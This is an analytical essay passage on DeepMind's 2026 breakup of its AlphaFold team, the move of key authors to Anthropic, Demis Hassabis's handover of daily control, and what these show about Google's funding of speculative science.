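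DeepMind mostly moved its AlphaFold scientists instead of dismissing them. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had reassigned most of the scientists who wrote the AlphaFold papers over the previous year. Some joined projects based on Gemini, and others went to enzyme design, nuclear fusion, genomics or Isomorphic Labs, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*. Nearly a quarter of the full-time DeepMind authors had left the company. Zeki's higher count of departures, 13 of 29, covers everyone named on the AlphaFold 2 paper.

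Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science work, said that for nine years the laboratory had organised its projects around "grand challenges", each with a concrete goal. DeepMind now also builds Gemini systems to help scientists in many fields and eventually automate some of their work.

The clearest sign of pressure to work on products is Google's reassignment of John Jumper, a Nobel laureate in chemistry. Earlier in 2026 he and Jonas Adler had moved to "Code Strike", a team set up to help Google catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI in AI programming tools. Within months both had announced that they were leaving for Anthropic. If keeping famous scientists is one of the returns on speculative science, Google may have lost some of that return by moving Jumper, though he might have left anyway.

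Political goodwill does not explain the timing well. Google had lost major American antitrust cases over search and advertising in 2024 and 2025, so it had more reason than usual to show that it benefits the public. But it kept AlphaFold's database free, which may preserve most of the goodwill at little cost.

### The change of leadership in August 2026

On 5 August Hassabis gave up daily control of DeepMind to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over operations, reporting to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. He also took over the development of Gemini, whose next major version was already months late. In a memo quoted by Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), Kavukcuoglu said his main concern was a clear path to delivering the company's plans for Gemini.

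Hassabis decided to release AlphaFold for free. If his enthusiasm was the main reason DeepMind did speculative science, it should do less now that he has a new job, even where the returns have not changed. This is an imperfect test, because he still advises Alphabet on science and plans to spend more time at Isomorphic.

Alphabet's shares fell by about 5 per cent on the news, according to *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026). Jeff Dean and three colleagues announced their departure the same day, so the fall can't show what investors thought of either change. Investors who thought DeepMind had been wasting money on science might have welcomed a manager focused on Gemini.

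Dean's new company, Discovery Loop, aims to automate research in science and engineering. He told The New York Times that outside a public company, the team could make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest. His remark suggests that even a company as rich as Alphabet did not give its senior scientists unlimited freedom. Alphabet is investing in Discovery Loop and will supply its cloud computing. It will therefore share in any success and gain a customer, while others help pay for the research.

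### Moving people to a better project

DeepMind replies that a well-run laboratory should move people when its priorities change. It told the Financial Times that the moves reflected its evolving scientific priorities, according to 凤凰网科技's *专注Gemini 谷歌解散AI系统AlphaFold团队* (2026). A spokesperson told Scientific American that many of them had happened more than a year earlier, before the latest run of departures.

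Outside biologists saw nothing wrong with breaking up the AlphaFold team, and keeping it together after it reached its goal would have been the kind of waste Jensen described. Researchers still struggle to predict how proteins change shape as they work and how other molecules bind to them. But outside groups can now build on AlphaFold to study these related problems, so DeepMind's scientists may contribute more by working on something else.

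The reply is strongest for the researchers who moved to enzymes, genomics and fusion, because they are still doing science. Nolan also reports Zeki's finding that DeepMind was gaining ground in machine learning for science, which would be strange if the company had stopped believing in it. The reply is weaker for those who moved to programming tools. Their transfer may have been sensible, but it shows that when Google was short of leading researchers, it expected more from them on a product than on another scientific problem.

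DeepMind could hire more scientists and still fund less speculative science than before, because some of the new work is meant for products from the start. Google can sell Gemini systems that help researchers, as it already does with AlphaEvolve. A team working on fusion or a new problem in biology, with nothing for Google to sell, would be better evidence that DeepMind still funds speculative science, especially if the team kept its staff the next time Gemini fell behind rival models.
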